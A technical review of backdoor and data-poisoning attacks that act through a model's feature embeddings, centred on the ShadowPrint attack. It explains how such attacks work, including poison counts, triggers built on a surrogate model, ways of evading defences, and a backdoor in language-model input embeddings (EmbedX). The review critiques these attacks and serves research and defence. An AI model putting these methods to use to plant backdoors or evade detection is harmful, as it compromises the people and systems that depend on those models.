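# Backdoor attacks that work through a model's feature embeddings

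## Backdoors, triggers and feature embeddings

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model give an output chosen by the attacker whenever an input has a particular pattern or property, called the trigger, without changing the model's behaviour on other inputs. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to data that someone else will train on. For example, a face-recognition system with a backdoor might identify every employee correctly under normal conditions, but identify anyone wearing a certain pair of purple sunglasses as the chief executive. Testing the system on ordinary photographs would not reveal the backdoor.

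For several years researchers chose triggers mostly for how they looked. A newer group of attacks computes the trigger from a neural network's internal representation of images. Feng, Chen and colleagues presented one of these, ShadowPrint, in *Poison in the Well* (2025). It reportedly succeeds on nearly every triggered image after the attacker alters about five training images in 50,000. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) reports similar figures for ShadowPrint's successor, Eminence. Judging these figures requires knowing how a classifier works internally and which images the success rates are calculated over.

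### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier assigns each image to one of $C$ classes, and it does so in two stages. All the layers except the last form a feature extractor, a function $h$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector of $p$ numbers, $h(x)$. The last layer is a linear classifier. It multiplies that vector by a weight matrix $W$, with one row per class, and adds a vector of constants $b$:

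$$\text{scores} = W\,h(x) + b$$

The network predicts the class with the highest score. The vector $h(x)$ is the image's feature embedding, and the space of all such vectors is feature space (some papers write "latent space" or "representation space"). *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that started research on backdoors in deep learning, used a handwritten-digit classifier that turns a 28 by 28 pixel image into 512 numbers. The classifier's last layer turns those into ten scores, one per digit.

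The extractor $h$ does nearly all the difficult processing. The last layer computes weighted sums of the 512 numbers, so it can only divide feature space with flat boundaries. It can tell cats from dogs only if the extractor has already mapped them to different regions. Training adjusts both stages together to reduce a loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. This pushes the extractor to give images with the same label similar vectors.

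This goes surprisingly far. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of network on seven image datasets and kept going long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. Write $\mu_c$ for the average embedding of the training images in class $c$. As training continued, the spread of embeddings around their own class average shrank towards zero, the class averages moved to equal distances and equal angles from one another, and the rows of $W$ lined up with those averages. The complicated network ended up following a very simple rule, which is to choose the class whose average embedding is nearest:

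$$\text{predicted class} = \arg\min_c \lVert h(x) - \mu_c \rVert$$

They named the pattern neural collapse. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), exact collapse occurs in idealised mathematical models, while in real networks the deepest features cluster more tightly than those of earlier layers but do not shrink to a point. Papyan and his coauthors measured the clustering on training images, and new images scatter more, as they must if a classifier gets some of them wrong.

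Under the nearest-average rule, an attacker can make the network call any picture a bird if the trigger moves that picture's embedding closer to the bird average than to any other class average. The size of the pixel change matters only through its effect on the embedding.

### A plain poisoning attack

In the simplest attack, the attacker picks a target class, say "bird", and a small patch, such as a black-and-white square for the corner of the image. The attacker pastes the patch onto some randomly chosen training images and changes their labels to the target class. The victim then trains as usual on a dataset that includes these poisoned samples. The poisoned images show horses, ships and frogs, and the patch is the only thing they share that could account for the label "bird", so a network that fits its training data closely will learn to associate the patch with the label. Afterwards,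 the attacker can paste the same patch onto any image to make the network classify it as a bird.

Gu and colleagues tried this first on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They trained a network with the single-pixel trigger for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images escaped the false label in any of them. Error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then put a backdoor in a road-sign detector, which classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker-like trigger as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

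A patch is easy to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, proposed mixing a pattern faintly into the whole picture instead, an approach now known as the Blended attack. With $k$ for the pattern and $x$ for the original image, the poisoned image is

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attacker can use a low $\alpha$ in the training data, which somebody may inspect, and a higher one when he activates the backdoor. On a set of about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people, 115 poisoned images with a pattern of random noise ($\alpha = 0.2$ in training, 0.5 afterwards) gave a success rate of 97.43%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 97.82%, against 97.83% for an unpoisoned model.

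One side experiment used a face-recognition network with a frozen feature extractor trained on clean data, so the poisoned images could only teach the last layer to label embeddings the extractor already produced. With a random-noise pattern as the trigger, 11 poisoned images were enough for 99.86% attack success. With a Hello Kitty cartoon, it took 1,154 images to reach 92.70%. The blend strengths differed, so the comparison is not clean, but some triggers seem to produce embeddings that are far easier to attach a label to.

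### Labels that give the attack away

Both attacks use dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned samples carry false labels. Anyone who looks at a picture of a frog labelled "bird" will notice the error, and a crude filter can help find the pictures to check. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how plausible their labels were. The 300 images with the least plausible labels included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

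Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and keeping their labels. Adding a patch to these images without changing them further hardly works. When Turner and colleagues patched a quarter of the images in a class, only one of the ten classes they tried went above 50% success. A network can easily classify a picture labelled "bird" from the bird, so it learns little from the patch. They therefore distorted the images slightly before adding the patch, so that a person would still see a bird but a network would find the image hard to classify. This made the patch more useful for classification during training, and 75 such images gave more than 50% success on half the classes.

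### Who controls what

The attacks also differ in the access and knowledge the attacker has. Gu and colleagues assumed that a customer pays an untrusted company to train a network. The company can change the data, the training settings or the finished weights, provided the network passes the customer's accuracy test. In some of the digit experiments, the attack worked only after they adjusted the training settings. Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who adds some images to the training set and knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the data.

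*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) classifies attack scenarios by what the victim gets from outside. If the victim gets only a dataset, the attacker controls the data and the defender controls everything else, and can clean the data before training. If the victim rents a training service, the attacker also controls training, and the defender can only repair the returned model or screen its inputs. If the victim downloads a finished model, the attacker has controlled everything up to its use. An attack that needs only the data will work in all three situations, so claims about data-only attacks deserve the closest look. *The Eminence in Shadow* calls the two broad families of attack "poisoning-based" and "model-supply"; other papers call the latter supply-chain attacks.

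An attacker who supplies only training data cannot inspect the victim's network, because it has not been trained yet. To compute a trigger or a distortion from a network's behaviour, the attacker needs a separate network, called a surrogate model, and the result may not work on the victim's network. The distortions in Turner's experiments came from a surrogate model.

### Success rates, poison rates and poison counts

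Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues count only images from other classes. Li and colleagues' definition does not exclude images from the target class, which hardly matters when ASR is near 100% but does when it is low. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a reasonably accurate model would score roughly 10% even if the trigger did nothing. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger, and a successful attack leaves it roughly unchanged.

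The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned, and the poison count is the number of poisoned samples. Papers mostly report the rate, but quite different situations can have the same rate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) therefore also defines a class poisoning ratio, which is the share of poisoned samples within a single class. The table converts the two rates that matter most for ShadowPrint into counts on its three test datasets. The brackets show each count as a percentage of the size of one class.

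| Dataset | Training images | Images per class | Poison rate 0.01% | Poison rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 images (0.1%) | 25 images (0.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 images (1%) | 25 images (5%) |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 | 500 | 10 images (2%) | 50 images (10%) |

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image belongs to the target class. A poisoning rate of 0.05% on TinyImageNet is only 50 images, but it means that one in ten of the target class's images carries the trigger.

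The same caution applies to the early face-recognition result. Its 115 poisons were about 0.02% of the photographs, but the average person in that dataset had fewer than 500 photographs, so the poisons would have made up roughly a fifth of the images under the target name. Chen and colleagues also had an attack that needed just five poisoned images and succeeded every time. Its trigger was one particular photograph, with a little noise allowed, so the attacker could not activate the backdoor by marking other pictures. A claim that five poisons are enough for a trigger that works on arbitrary images is much stronger.

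### How many poisons early attacks used

Gu and colleagues remarked that their digit attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were backdoored, which is thousands of images. They had no reason to use fewer, since their attacker ran the training. High rates nevertheless remained conventional. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard benchmark for attacks and defences, includes tests at 10% and 1%, or 5,000 and 500 images on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues describe 0.1% or higher as the common setting.

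Turner and colleagues repeated the BadNets patch attack on CIFAR-10 to see how many poisons it needed, and about 75 images, or 0.15%, were enough for it to be very successful. A rate of 0.01%, or five images, is better compared with that figure than with 10%, which overstates the progress as a thousandfold improvement. Even the comparison between 75 images and five is rough, because the number of poisons needed depends on how the victim trains the model. In Turner and colleagues' clean-label experiments, randomly flipping and cropping the training images, a common practice, made a patch in a single corner essentially useless, so they had to put it in all four corners.

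### From the trigger's look to its embedding

Researchers turned their attention to embeddings largely because of defences. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that attackers first made triggers fainter and then made the labels consistent with the images. Defenders responded by examining feature space, where poisoned images often form a group apart from the clean images of the target class. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examined this separation. Invisible triggers could stand out in feature space even more than crude patches. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps because a small change to the pixels needs a stronger effect on the features to succeed. Attackers had already begun to use embeddings by then. In the Hidden Trigger attack, described in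 *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the poisons are correctly labelled images that don't contain the trigger but whose embeddings lie close to those of images that do. Feng and colleagues give another reason to use embeddings, which has less to do with hiding. They argue that earlier work focused on the trigger's appearance and neglected its interaction with feature space, and that if a trigger already gives different images nearly the same embedding before the victim starts training, the model has much less to learn from the poisoned samples.

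## What it means for a backdoor to operate in feature space

Every backdoor in an image classifier depends on feature space in a trivial sense, because a trigger can change the predicted class only by changing the embedding $h(x)$. This is true whether the trigger is a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit or a pattern computed from a network's internals. Researchers mean something stronger when they say that an attack operates in feature space, but they use the phrase in different ways.

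Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, gave a formal definition ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). They write $T(x)$ for the image $x$ after the attacker has applied the trigger, and they call the attack a feature-space attack if the difference between $T(x)$ and $x$ is not constant. In other words, the trigger has to change different images in different ways. Features don't come into it. In the Blended attack, with pattern $k$ and strength $\alpha$, the difference is

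$$T(x) - x = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x - x = \alpha(k - x)$$

which depends on $x$, so the faint Hello Kitty of 2017 qualifies as a feature-space attack. A fixed pattern added to every image does not qualify, even if the attacker computed it entirely from embeddings. Cheng and colleagues accept at least the first consequence, since they describe existing pixel-space attacks as instances of their definition.

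In their paper on parameter space, Xu, Koffas and their coauthors use "feature-space attack" for an attack designed so that triggered images do not stand out from clean ones in feature space. Feng and colleagues describe ShadowPrint in similar terms, but they do so because they chose its trigger for its effect on embeddings. An attack can have either property without the other. The attacks fall into four families according to what the attacker controls, where the trigger lies and what the attacker optimises.

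### Triggers computed from a surrogate's embeddings

ShadowPrint belongs to the first family. The attacker uses a surrogate model to adjust an image-sized pattern until images blended with it get similar embeddings, then blends the pattern into a few training images. The victim trains as usual. Eminence works in the same way, but according to *The Eminence in Shadow*, its trigger moves embeddings into a thin, sparsely populated region where several classes meet. The older Hidden Trigger attack is similar, except that its trigger is a fixed patch and the attacker uses embeddings only to compute the poisoned images.

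Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FFCBA*, applied the idea to a harder problem. They wanted a clean-label attack in which the attacker can pick any class as the target at test time. A generator network produces a separate faint noise pattern for each image and each target class. Yin and colleagues train it against a surrogate model, and one part of its loss is the distance between the triggered image's embedding and the average embedding $\mu_c$ of clean images in the target class $c$:

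$$\lVert h_s(x + n_c(x)) - \mu_c \rVert_1$$

Here $h_s$ is the surrogate's feature extractor and $n_c(x)$ is the noise for image $x$ and class $c$. Another part of the loss trains the generator to make the surrogate assign the triggered image to class $c$. Yin and colleagues considered this requirement too weak by itself. When a dataset has few classes, each class occupies a large region of feature space, and triggered images can be scattered widely within it.

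At a poison rate of 0.4%, the attack's average success rate exceeded 99% on three datasets and two victim architectures. On CIFAR-10, that means poisoning 200 images, eight times as many as ShadowPrint does at 0.05%. But the 200 images cover ten target classes, so each class gets 20, slightly fewer than the 25 ShadowPrint uses for one class.

Yin and colleagues tested how much the embeddings contribute to this success by removing parts of the loss one at a time and attacking a CIFAR-10 model. They used two versions of the generator, one trained on images from the target class and one trained mostly on images from other classes. Removing the embedding term, which pulls embeddings towards the class average, reduced success from over 99% to 82.70% for the first version and 96.02% for the second. Removing the classification term reduced it to 64.68% and 95.51%. The embedding term therefore helps,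 but the ordinary classification term mattered at least as much. The choice of training images also mattered. When the victim's architecture differed from the surrogate's, success fell as low as 62.08% for the version trained on target-class images, but stayed above 99% in every test for the other version.

Yin and colleagues also report that seven published defences failed against their attack, FFCBA. Some of those failures may have little to do with embeddings. Neural Cleanse, one of the seven, computes the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to each class, and flags the model if one class needs an exceptionally small pattern. FFCBA targets every class, so there may be no single class that stands out. Yin and colleagues make the same point about EBBA, a defence that checks whether any single label gets abnormally high values in the model's output.

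### Training that hides triggered images

In the second family, the attacker controls the training and uses that control to make the embeddings of triggered and clean images overlap. The trigger can be ordinary. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, used a visible white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner and poisoned 5% of the training images. They hid the trigger's effect on the embeddings, and several defences of the time that relied on this effect largely failed to remove the backdoor.

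*DEFEAT*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, combined this approach with a faint noise trigger, using the same pattern for every image. The attack succeeded 98.76% to 99.98% of the time across three datasets and three architectures, and clean accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of an unpoisoned model's. Ordinary BadNets patches also succeeded more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 in the same experiments, so the constraint on embeddings, which is meant to conceal the attack, did little to raise the success rate on that dataset.

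If a triggered image had exactly the same final embedding as its clean original, the last layer would give both images the same class, and the attack would fail. But a triggered frog's embedding can safely resemble those of clean birds if "bird" is the target class.

An attacker who only supplies data cannot shape the victim's training in this way. Xu, Koffas and their coauthors list some attacks in which the attacker seeks the same kind of concealment through the choice of poisoned data alone, but researchers usually assume that the victim of an attack in this family receives a finished model.

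### A style as the trigger

Cheng and colleagues used their definition to build an attack whose trigger is the look of a photo taken at sunset. They trained a style-transfer network on 250 sunset photographs and some of the ordinary training images, and it learned to give any picture this look. The trigger has no fixed pattern because its pixels differ in every image. The attacker controls both the data and the training, and releases the finished model.

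After poisoning, nine classifiers assigned between 85.2% and 99.9% of the sunset images to the target class. Models without the backdoor still recognised the true class of 55% to 88% of these images, so the content of the pictures remains recognisable. Their accuracy did drop noticeably in most cases, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the models never having seen the style in training.

Cheng and colleagues found that a simple colour filter that made images purplish also activated the backdoor in the model they initially poisoned. The sunset images had a purplish tint, and the network could fit the false labels using the tint alone. They had to retrain the model repeatedly to rule out such shortcuts. So "high-level property" describes the change that the attacker makes to the image, while the network may respond to something much cruder.

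### Attacks on word embeddings and on clusters

Two recent attacks have "embedding" or "clustering" in their descriptions but have a looser connection to ShadowPrint than the vocabulary suggests.

In a language model, "embedding" often refers to the vector that represents each word, or piece of a word, at the start of the computation. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedX*, use such a vector as the trigger. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't improve a trigger word in small steps, but a vector can be adjusted smoothly until it produces the output the attacker wants. Yan and colleagues then tie several words to the same vector, so that "truck" could activate the backdoor for an American user and "lorry" for a British one. They report success rates near 100% on four language models. Users can type words but can't enter vectors, so the attacker must control the model to connect the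 two. Yan and colleagues assume a malicious provider who controls the whole training process. Their trigger enters at the start of the network, while the embedding that matters to ShadowPrint's attacker is at the end.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on systems that sort unlabelled images into groups. The victim's network receives two randomly altered versions of each image, such as different crops or colours, and learns to give both versions similar embeddings and put them in the same group. The attacker only adds small patches to some of the images, since there are no labels to change. A patch that survives the alterations is easy for the network to match, so images with the same patch end up with similar embeddings. After training, a patch on a new image can put it in the wrong group.

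The attack used poison rates of 5% to 20%, or 650 to 2,600 of the 13,000 images in ImageNet-10, one of the test datasets. When Zhou and colleagues added the patches to images given to a clean model, clustering accuracy on ImageNet-10 fell only from 89.5% to 89.0%, so the damage comes from the poisoned training. "Hidden" in the title refers to the model's normal behaviour on clean images, and the patch itself may be visible.

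In this case clustering is the victim's task, whereas in ShadowPrint the attacker does the clustering on a surrogate model before the victim has trained anything. The high poison rates here are not evidence against ShadowPrint's low ones, because the attackers have different goals and the victims use different training methods.

| Family | What the attacker controls | Where the trigger lies | What the attacker optimises |
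|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate-optimised triggers (ShadowPrint, Eminence, FFCBA; the Hidden Trigger attack is a close relative) | A small part of the training data, plus a surrogate model | Pixels | The trigger, or the poisoned images, using the surrogate's embeddings |
| Concealment during training (Tan and Shokri, DEFEAT) | Data and training | Pixels | The victim's model, so that triggered and clean embeddings overlap |
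| Style triggers (Cheng and colleagues) | Data and training | A visual style, which changes every image differently | A network that applies the style, then the victim's model |
| Attack on word embeddings (EmbedX) | Data and training | A vector at the input of a language model | That vector, and the words tied to it |
| Attack on clustering (Zhou and colleagues) | Data only, without labels | A small patch of pixels | No embedding objective; the victim's own training draws patched images together |

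The last two rows make up the fourth family. They have little in common except that each directly attacks a representation or a grouping instead of the usual target, a label.

### Two opposite aims of alignment

Papers in the first two families all describe aligning embeddings, but the two families use different techniques.

One aim is convergence. The attacker wants any two triggered images to get nearly the same embedding, whatever the pictures show:

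$$h(T(x_i)) \approx h(T(x_j)) \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

The other aim is concealment. The attacker wants the triggered images, taken together, to be distributed in feature space like clean images, ideally like clean images of the target class. Write $P$ for the distribution of embeddings and $D_c$ for the clean images in target class $c$:

$$P\big(h(T(x))\big) \approx P\big(h(x') \mid x' \in D_c\big)$$

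Convergence and concealment don't imply each other. If the triggered images form a tight clump far away from every clean image, they have converged perfectly, but this is about the worst case for concealment because a defender who plots the embeddings will see the clump. If the triggered images are instead scattered evenly among the clean bird images, they are well hidden but no closer to one another than bird images usually are.

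ShadowPrint aims for convergence. Its loss compares triggered images with one another and has no term for clean images or for the target class. Feng and colleagues say that the clustering also makes the attack stealthier, but that does not follow from the loss and would have to be shown by experiment. Tan and Shokri aim for concealment. FFCBA does some of both, because images that all move towards the average of the target class also move towards each other. Convergence could still undermine concealment, because a defender who measured how tightly the images cluster might find the triggered ones if they sat much closer to the average than clean images do.

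It also matters which network the embeddings come from. ShadowPrint's attacker clusters the embeddings of triggered images in a surrogate model before the victim trains its own. Defences that look for separate groups examine the victim's model after it has trained on the poisoned samples. By then, a successful backdoor has moved most triggered images into the target class's region of feature space, regardless of how the surrogate embedded them. But they may occupy a part of that region that contains no clean images, so a high success rate doesn't show whether a defender could separate the two.

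### ShadowPrint's trigger is still made of pixels

Only ShadowPrint's objective is in feature space. The attacker mixes the trigger into the image with the Blended attack's formula, and the victim receives only images and, in the dirty-label version, false labels. Feng and colleagues are therefore only partly right to say that ShadowPrint directly targets the model's internal representations.

Contrasting "feature-space triggers" with "pixel-level triggers" confuses where the trigger is with how the attacker chose it. ShadowPrint and the Hello Kitty blend both put the trigger in the pixels, but the attacker chooses it differently in each. A defence that inspects or alters pixels therefore still has something to act on. Experiments would have to show whether it works against ShadowPrint, but the label "feature-space attack" is no reason to assume that it can't.

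A pattern might also bring embeddings together without being designed to. When the feature extractor was frozen, Chen and colleagues' random-noise pattern needed far fewer poisoned images than their Hello Kitty cartoon, perhaps because the noise happened to give very different faces similar embeddings. If so, it had the property that ShadowPrint's attacker tries to produce. A definition therefore has to be based on either the attacker's method or the result. The method is the better choice because the result depends on which network the victim trains.

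### Patterns that need no poisoning

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes an unpoisoned model misclassify most of the images to which it is added. An attacker can compute one on a surrogate model, and it may well move many images into the same part of feature space. Someone who watched only the deployed system could not easily tell it from a backdoor trigger, because in both cases the model misclassifies an image that has a strange pattern over it.

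Xu, Koffas and their coauthors point out that every backdoor changes the model's parameters, wherever its trigger lies. A universal perturbation does not change them, but exploits weaknesses that ordinary training has already produced. A victim who deleted every poisoned image before training would therefore prevent the backdoor but would still be vulnerable to the perturbation.

The boundary is blurred in practice because some attackers use both. Zhao and colleagues computed DEFEAT's noise pattern to push images towards the target class on a clean model, then trained the model to respond to it. Yin and colleagues tested their noise patterns without poisoning. They trained the noise generator against one architecture on the 100-class dataset ImageNet100, then applied the noise to two unpoisoned models with other architectures. It succeeded on 29.72% and 27.28% of images. With poisoning, both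 rates were above 99%.

Yin and colleagues conclude that their attack depends on the backdoor, and the gap of about 70 percentage points supports them. But if the two lower figures count images classified as the chosen class, random guessing would give only about 1%, so the noise had a large effect even without poisoned training. The figures would probably be higher still for an unpoisoned model with the same architecture as the surrogate, since the generator was trained to fool that architecture. A success rate near 100% therefore can't be attributed to a few poisoned samples until someone tests the same trigger on an unpoisoned model, a test this report calls the zero-poison control.

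### Mislabelling a whole class

*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack in which images from a category the classifier isn't meant to recognize are inserted into the training set with the label of a known class. The model learns to treat the unknown category as a variety of the known one, so the attacker doesn't need to add a pattern to any image. The paper suggests that the attack could be used to defeat an access-control system or to have an enemy classified as a friend.

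To test it on CIFAR-10, they removed one class from the list of labels and relabeled all of its training images as another class, the target. They repeated this for all 90 ordered pairs of classes. On average, the models classified 93.4% of new images from the removed class as the target, and accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, this success rate was 77.2%.

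A clean model with only nine labels must put every picture of the missing class under one of them, so some of its errors will happen to match the attacker's choice. For any missing class, the shares that go to the nine labels add up to 100%, so the average over all possible targets is 100/9, or about 11%. The attack does far better than this baseline, but relabelling a whole CIFAR-10 class means using 5,000 poisoned images alongside 45,000 clean ones. That is a thousand times as many poisoned images as ShadowPrint's smallest attack uses.

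This attack could count as a backdoor if a trigger can be any property of the input, including being an aeroplane. But an attacker can't add that property to a picture of a frog the way they can add a patch, a noise pattern or a sunset tint. Yang and colleagues treat the attack as a separate kind of poisoning. They also distinguish it from semantic backdoors, where the attacker relabels images of known classes that share some attribute, because those attacks still need a trigger-like condition at test time.

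The attack has no feature-space objective either, since the attacker only changes labels, but it can still leave traces in feature space. Yang and colleagues detect it by searching for an input that the model confidently assigns to a known class even though the input's internal representation resembles none of the known classes. Their method's area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect detection, was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on the TinyImageNet subset, compared with 0.60 and 0.36 for Neural Cleanse.

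### A definition

These cases suggest a narrow definition. A trigger is feature-aligned if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a transformation $T$ that the attacker can apply to arbitrary inputs.
2. The attacker chose $T$ by optimising a quantity computed from the embeddings $h_s(T(x))$ that a surrogate model gives to triggered inputs.

An attack with such a trigger $T$ is a backdoor attack to the extent that poisoned training makes $T$ succeed more often than it does on an unpoisoned model.

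ShadowPrint, Eminence and FFCBA have feature-aligned triggers in this sense. The Hidden Trigger attack nearly qualifies, but its patch is fixed and the attacker optimises only the poisoned images. Tan and Shokri's white square and DEFEAT's noise pattern don't qualify, because the attackers shaped the embeddings by changing the victim's model, not the trigger. The sunset style doesn't qualify either, because it came from a network trained to imitate photographs. EmbedX's trigger is a vector at the input of a language model, and the latent-class attack has no transformation $T$.

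The definition deliberately omits how triggered images are arranged in the feature space of the victim's trained model. They may or may not lie close together, and they may or may not be hidden among clean images. The attacker optimised the trigger on a different network, so both properties have to be measured on the victim's model.

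## How clustering-based alignment builds a trigger: the ShadowPrint attack

For a backdoor to work, the victim's network has to learn from poisoned samples to treat triggered images as one group, even though they show horses, ships and frogs, and to connect that group with the target label. In an ordinary attack, the network learns both during the victim's training, and Feng and colleagues argue that this is why such attacks need many poisoned samples. In ShadowPrint, the attacker does the grouping in advance by searching for a trigger that already gives different images similar features in a surrogate model, so the victim's training only has to connect the group with the target label.

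### Splitting the backdoor into two terms

ShadowPrint applies its trigger with the formula of the Blended attack. The trigger $t$ is a pattern as large as the image, and the trigger weight $w$ sets how strongly it shows:

$$T(x,t) = (1-w)\,x + w\,t$$

Blending the same pattern into two images brings their pixels a little closer together, but the choice of pattern has no effect on how much closer, because $t$ cancels out:

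$$T(x_i,t) - T(x_j,t) = (1-w)(x_i - x_j)$$

At $w = 0.2$, any two images stay 80% as far apart as they were, whatever the pattern. So if one pattern groups images better than another, the reason must be how a network responds to it.

An attacker normally wants to minimise $\mathcal{L}(f(T(x_i,t)), y_t)$, where $f$ is the network, $y_t$ is the target label and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that measures how far the network's output is from that label. Feng and colleagues propose writing the same goal with two terms:

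$$\min \sum_{i,j:\,i\neq j} D\big(f(T(x_j,t)),\,f(T(x_i,t))\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x_i,t)),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $D$ is a distance measure. The $D$ term is small when the network treats all triggered images alike, and the $\mathcal{L}$ term is small when the network gives them the target label.

This is more a reinterpretation of the goal than a derivation. If a network assigns every triggered image to "bird" with full confidence, its outputs are identical and the distance term is already zero, so adding that term doesn't change what counts as a perfect backdoor. The split isolates a part of the attack that needs no target label. If a network classified every triggered frog and horse as a ship with full confidence, the distance term would also be zero, and an attacker who wanted "bird" would only have to change that group's label.

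A backdoor can work without tight clustering. The last layer divides feature space with flat boundaries, so triggered images can be widely scattered as long as they all fall on the target class's side. The argument for clustering is that it makes the labelling easy to learn from few examples.

### The loss and a worked example

To find the trigger, the attacker starts with a pattern of random noise, blends it into a batch of images, computes the surrogate's vector for each blended image, and adjusts the pattern. The surrogate itself stays fixed. With $Z_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th triggered image and $N$ for the number of images, the paper gives this loss:

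$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(Z_i, Z_j)$$

Each term is a cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

This formula does not contain $y_t$. The target class enters only through the labels of the poisoned samples, so the attacker could compute the trigger before choosing a target and could in principle use the same pattern for any class. FFCBA, in contrast, pulls embeddings towards the average of a chosen class. Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023, also does this in a looser sense. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, the Narcissus attacker trains a surrogate on public images together with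 the target class, then looks for a pattern that drives inputs strongly towards that class.

An example with two-dimensional embeddings shows what alignment does. Suppose the surrogate maps a frog to $(1,0)$ and a ship to $(0,1)$. Their cosine is 0. Now suppose that a trigger adds $(3,3)$ to both embeddings, which moves them to $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$. Both vectors have length 5, so

$$\cos = \frac{4\cdot 3 + 3\cdot 4}{5\cdot 5} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96$$

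The difference between the frog and the ship is still $(1,-1)$. But the trigger has added the same, much larger component to both vectors, so they now point almost the same way.

The benefit to the attacker is clearest if the victim trains only the last layer. Take one poisoned sample with embedding $z$, and let $p$ be the probability that the network currently gives to the target class. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, one training step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta(1-p)z$ to the target's row of weights. Ignoring the constant $b$, the target's score for any other image with embedding $z'$ then rises by

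$$\eta(1-p)\,z\cdot z'$$

Without the trigger, the dot product between the frog and the ship is 0, so training the last layer on a frog labelled "bird" would not change the ship's "bird" score. With the trigger on both, the dot product is 24. Training on a single mislabelled frog then raises the triggered ship's "bird" score almost as much as the triggered frog's own, since that frog's dot product with itself is 25. The score of the ordinary frog at $(1,0)$ rises too, but its dot product with the triggered frog is only 4.

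The example simplifies the attacker's task in two ways. The trigger shifts every embedding by the same amount, while in a real network the shift depends on the image. A real victim also usually trains the extractor, so the attacker can only predict from the surrogate's embeddings how the victim's network will respond to the trigger.

Cosine similarity also ignores length, so the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(100,0)$ have a cosine similarity of 1 although they are far apart. Images can therefore have embeddings that point in the same direction without forming a compact cluster. This matters less when the last layer is linear, because stretching an embedding multiplies all the scores $W h(x)$ by the same factor. Their order stays the same, apart from the effect of the bias $b$.

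### The sign of the printed loss

Minimising the loss as printed does the opposite of what the attack needs. In the example there are two ordered pairs and $N^2 = 4$, so the loss is 0 before the trigger and $(0.96 + 0.96)/4 = 0.48$ after it. An attacker who minimised this loss would reject the trigger that aligned the embeddings and prefer one that added $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. That trigger would move the frog to $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and the ship to $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which point in opposite directions and give a loss of −0.5.

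The problem isn't peculiar to two images. If $\bar u$ is the average of the $N$ vectors after each has been scaled to length 1, the loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \lVert \bar u\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N}$$

The loss is largest, at $1 - 1/N$, when all the vectors point the same way, and smallest, at $-1/N$, when their directions cancel out. Feng and colleagues write that minimising the loss encourages higher cosine similarity, but that would be true only if the formula had a minus sign in front.

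This is probably an error in the write-up, not the experiments. The successor paper, *The Eminence in Shadow*, minimises the Euclidean distance between triggered embeddings, which does pull them together. But the ShadowPrint results aren't enough to confirm which sign the code used, because they don't include cosine similarity before and after optimisation, and the figure of poisoned images gathering in feature space is a schematic.

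A high success rate doesn't prove that clustering makes the trigger work. A simple check would be to skip the optimisation and blend in the random noise it starts from. The reported ablations, experiments that vary one part of an attack at a time, cover the poison rate, the trigger weight and the amount of data, but not this. The check matters because Chen and colleagues had already found random noise to be a potent trigger against a frozen feature extractor. Without results for unoptimised noise, it is unclear how much of ShadowPrint's success comes from clustering and how much from covering the whole image with a pattern unlike anything in the clean data.

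### Embeddings or class scores?

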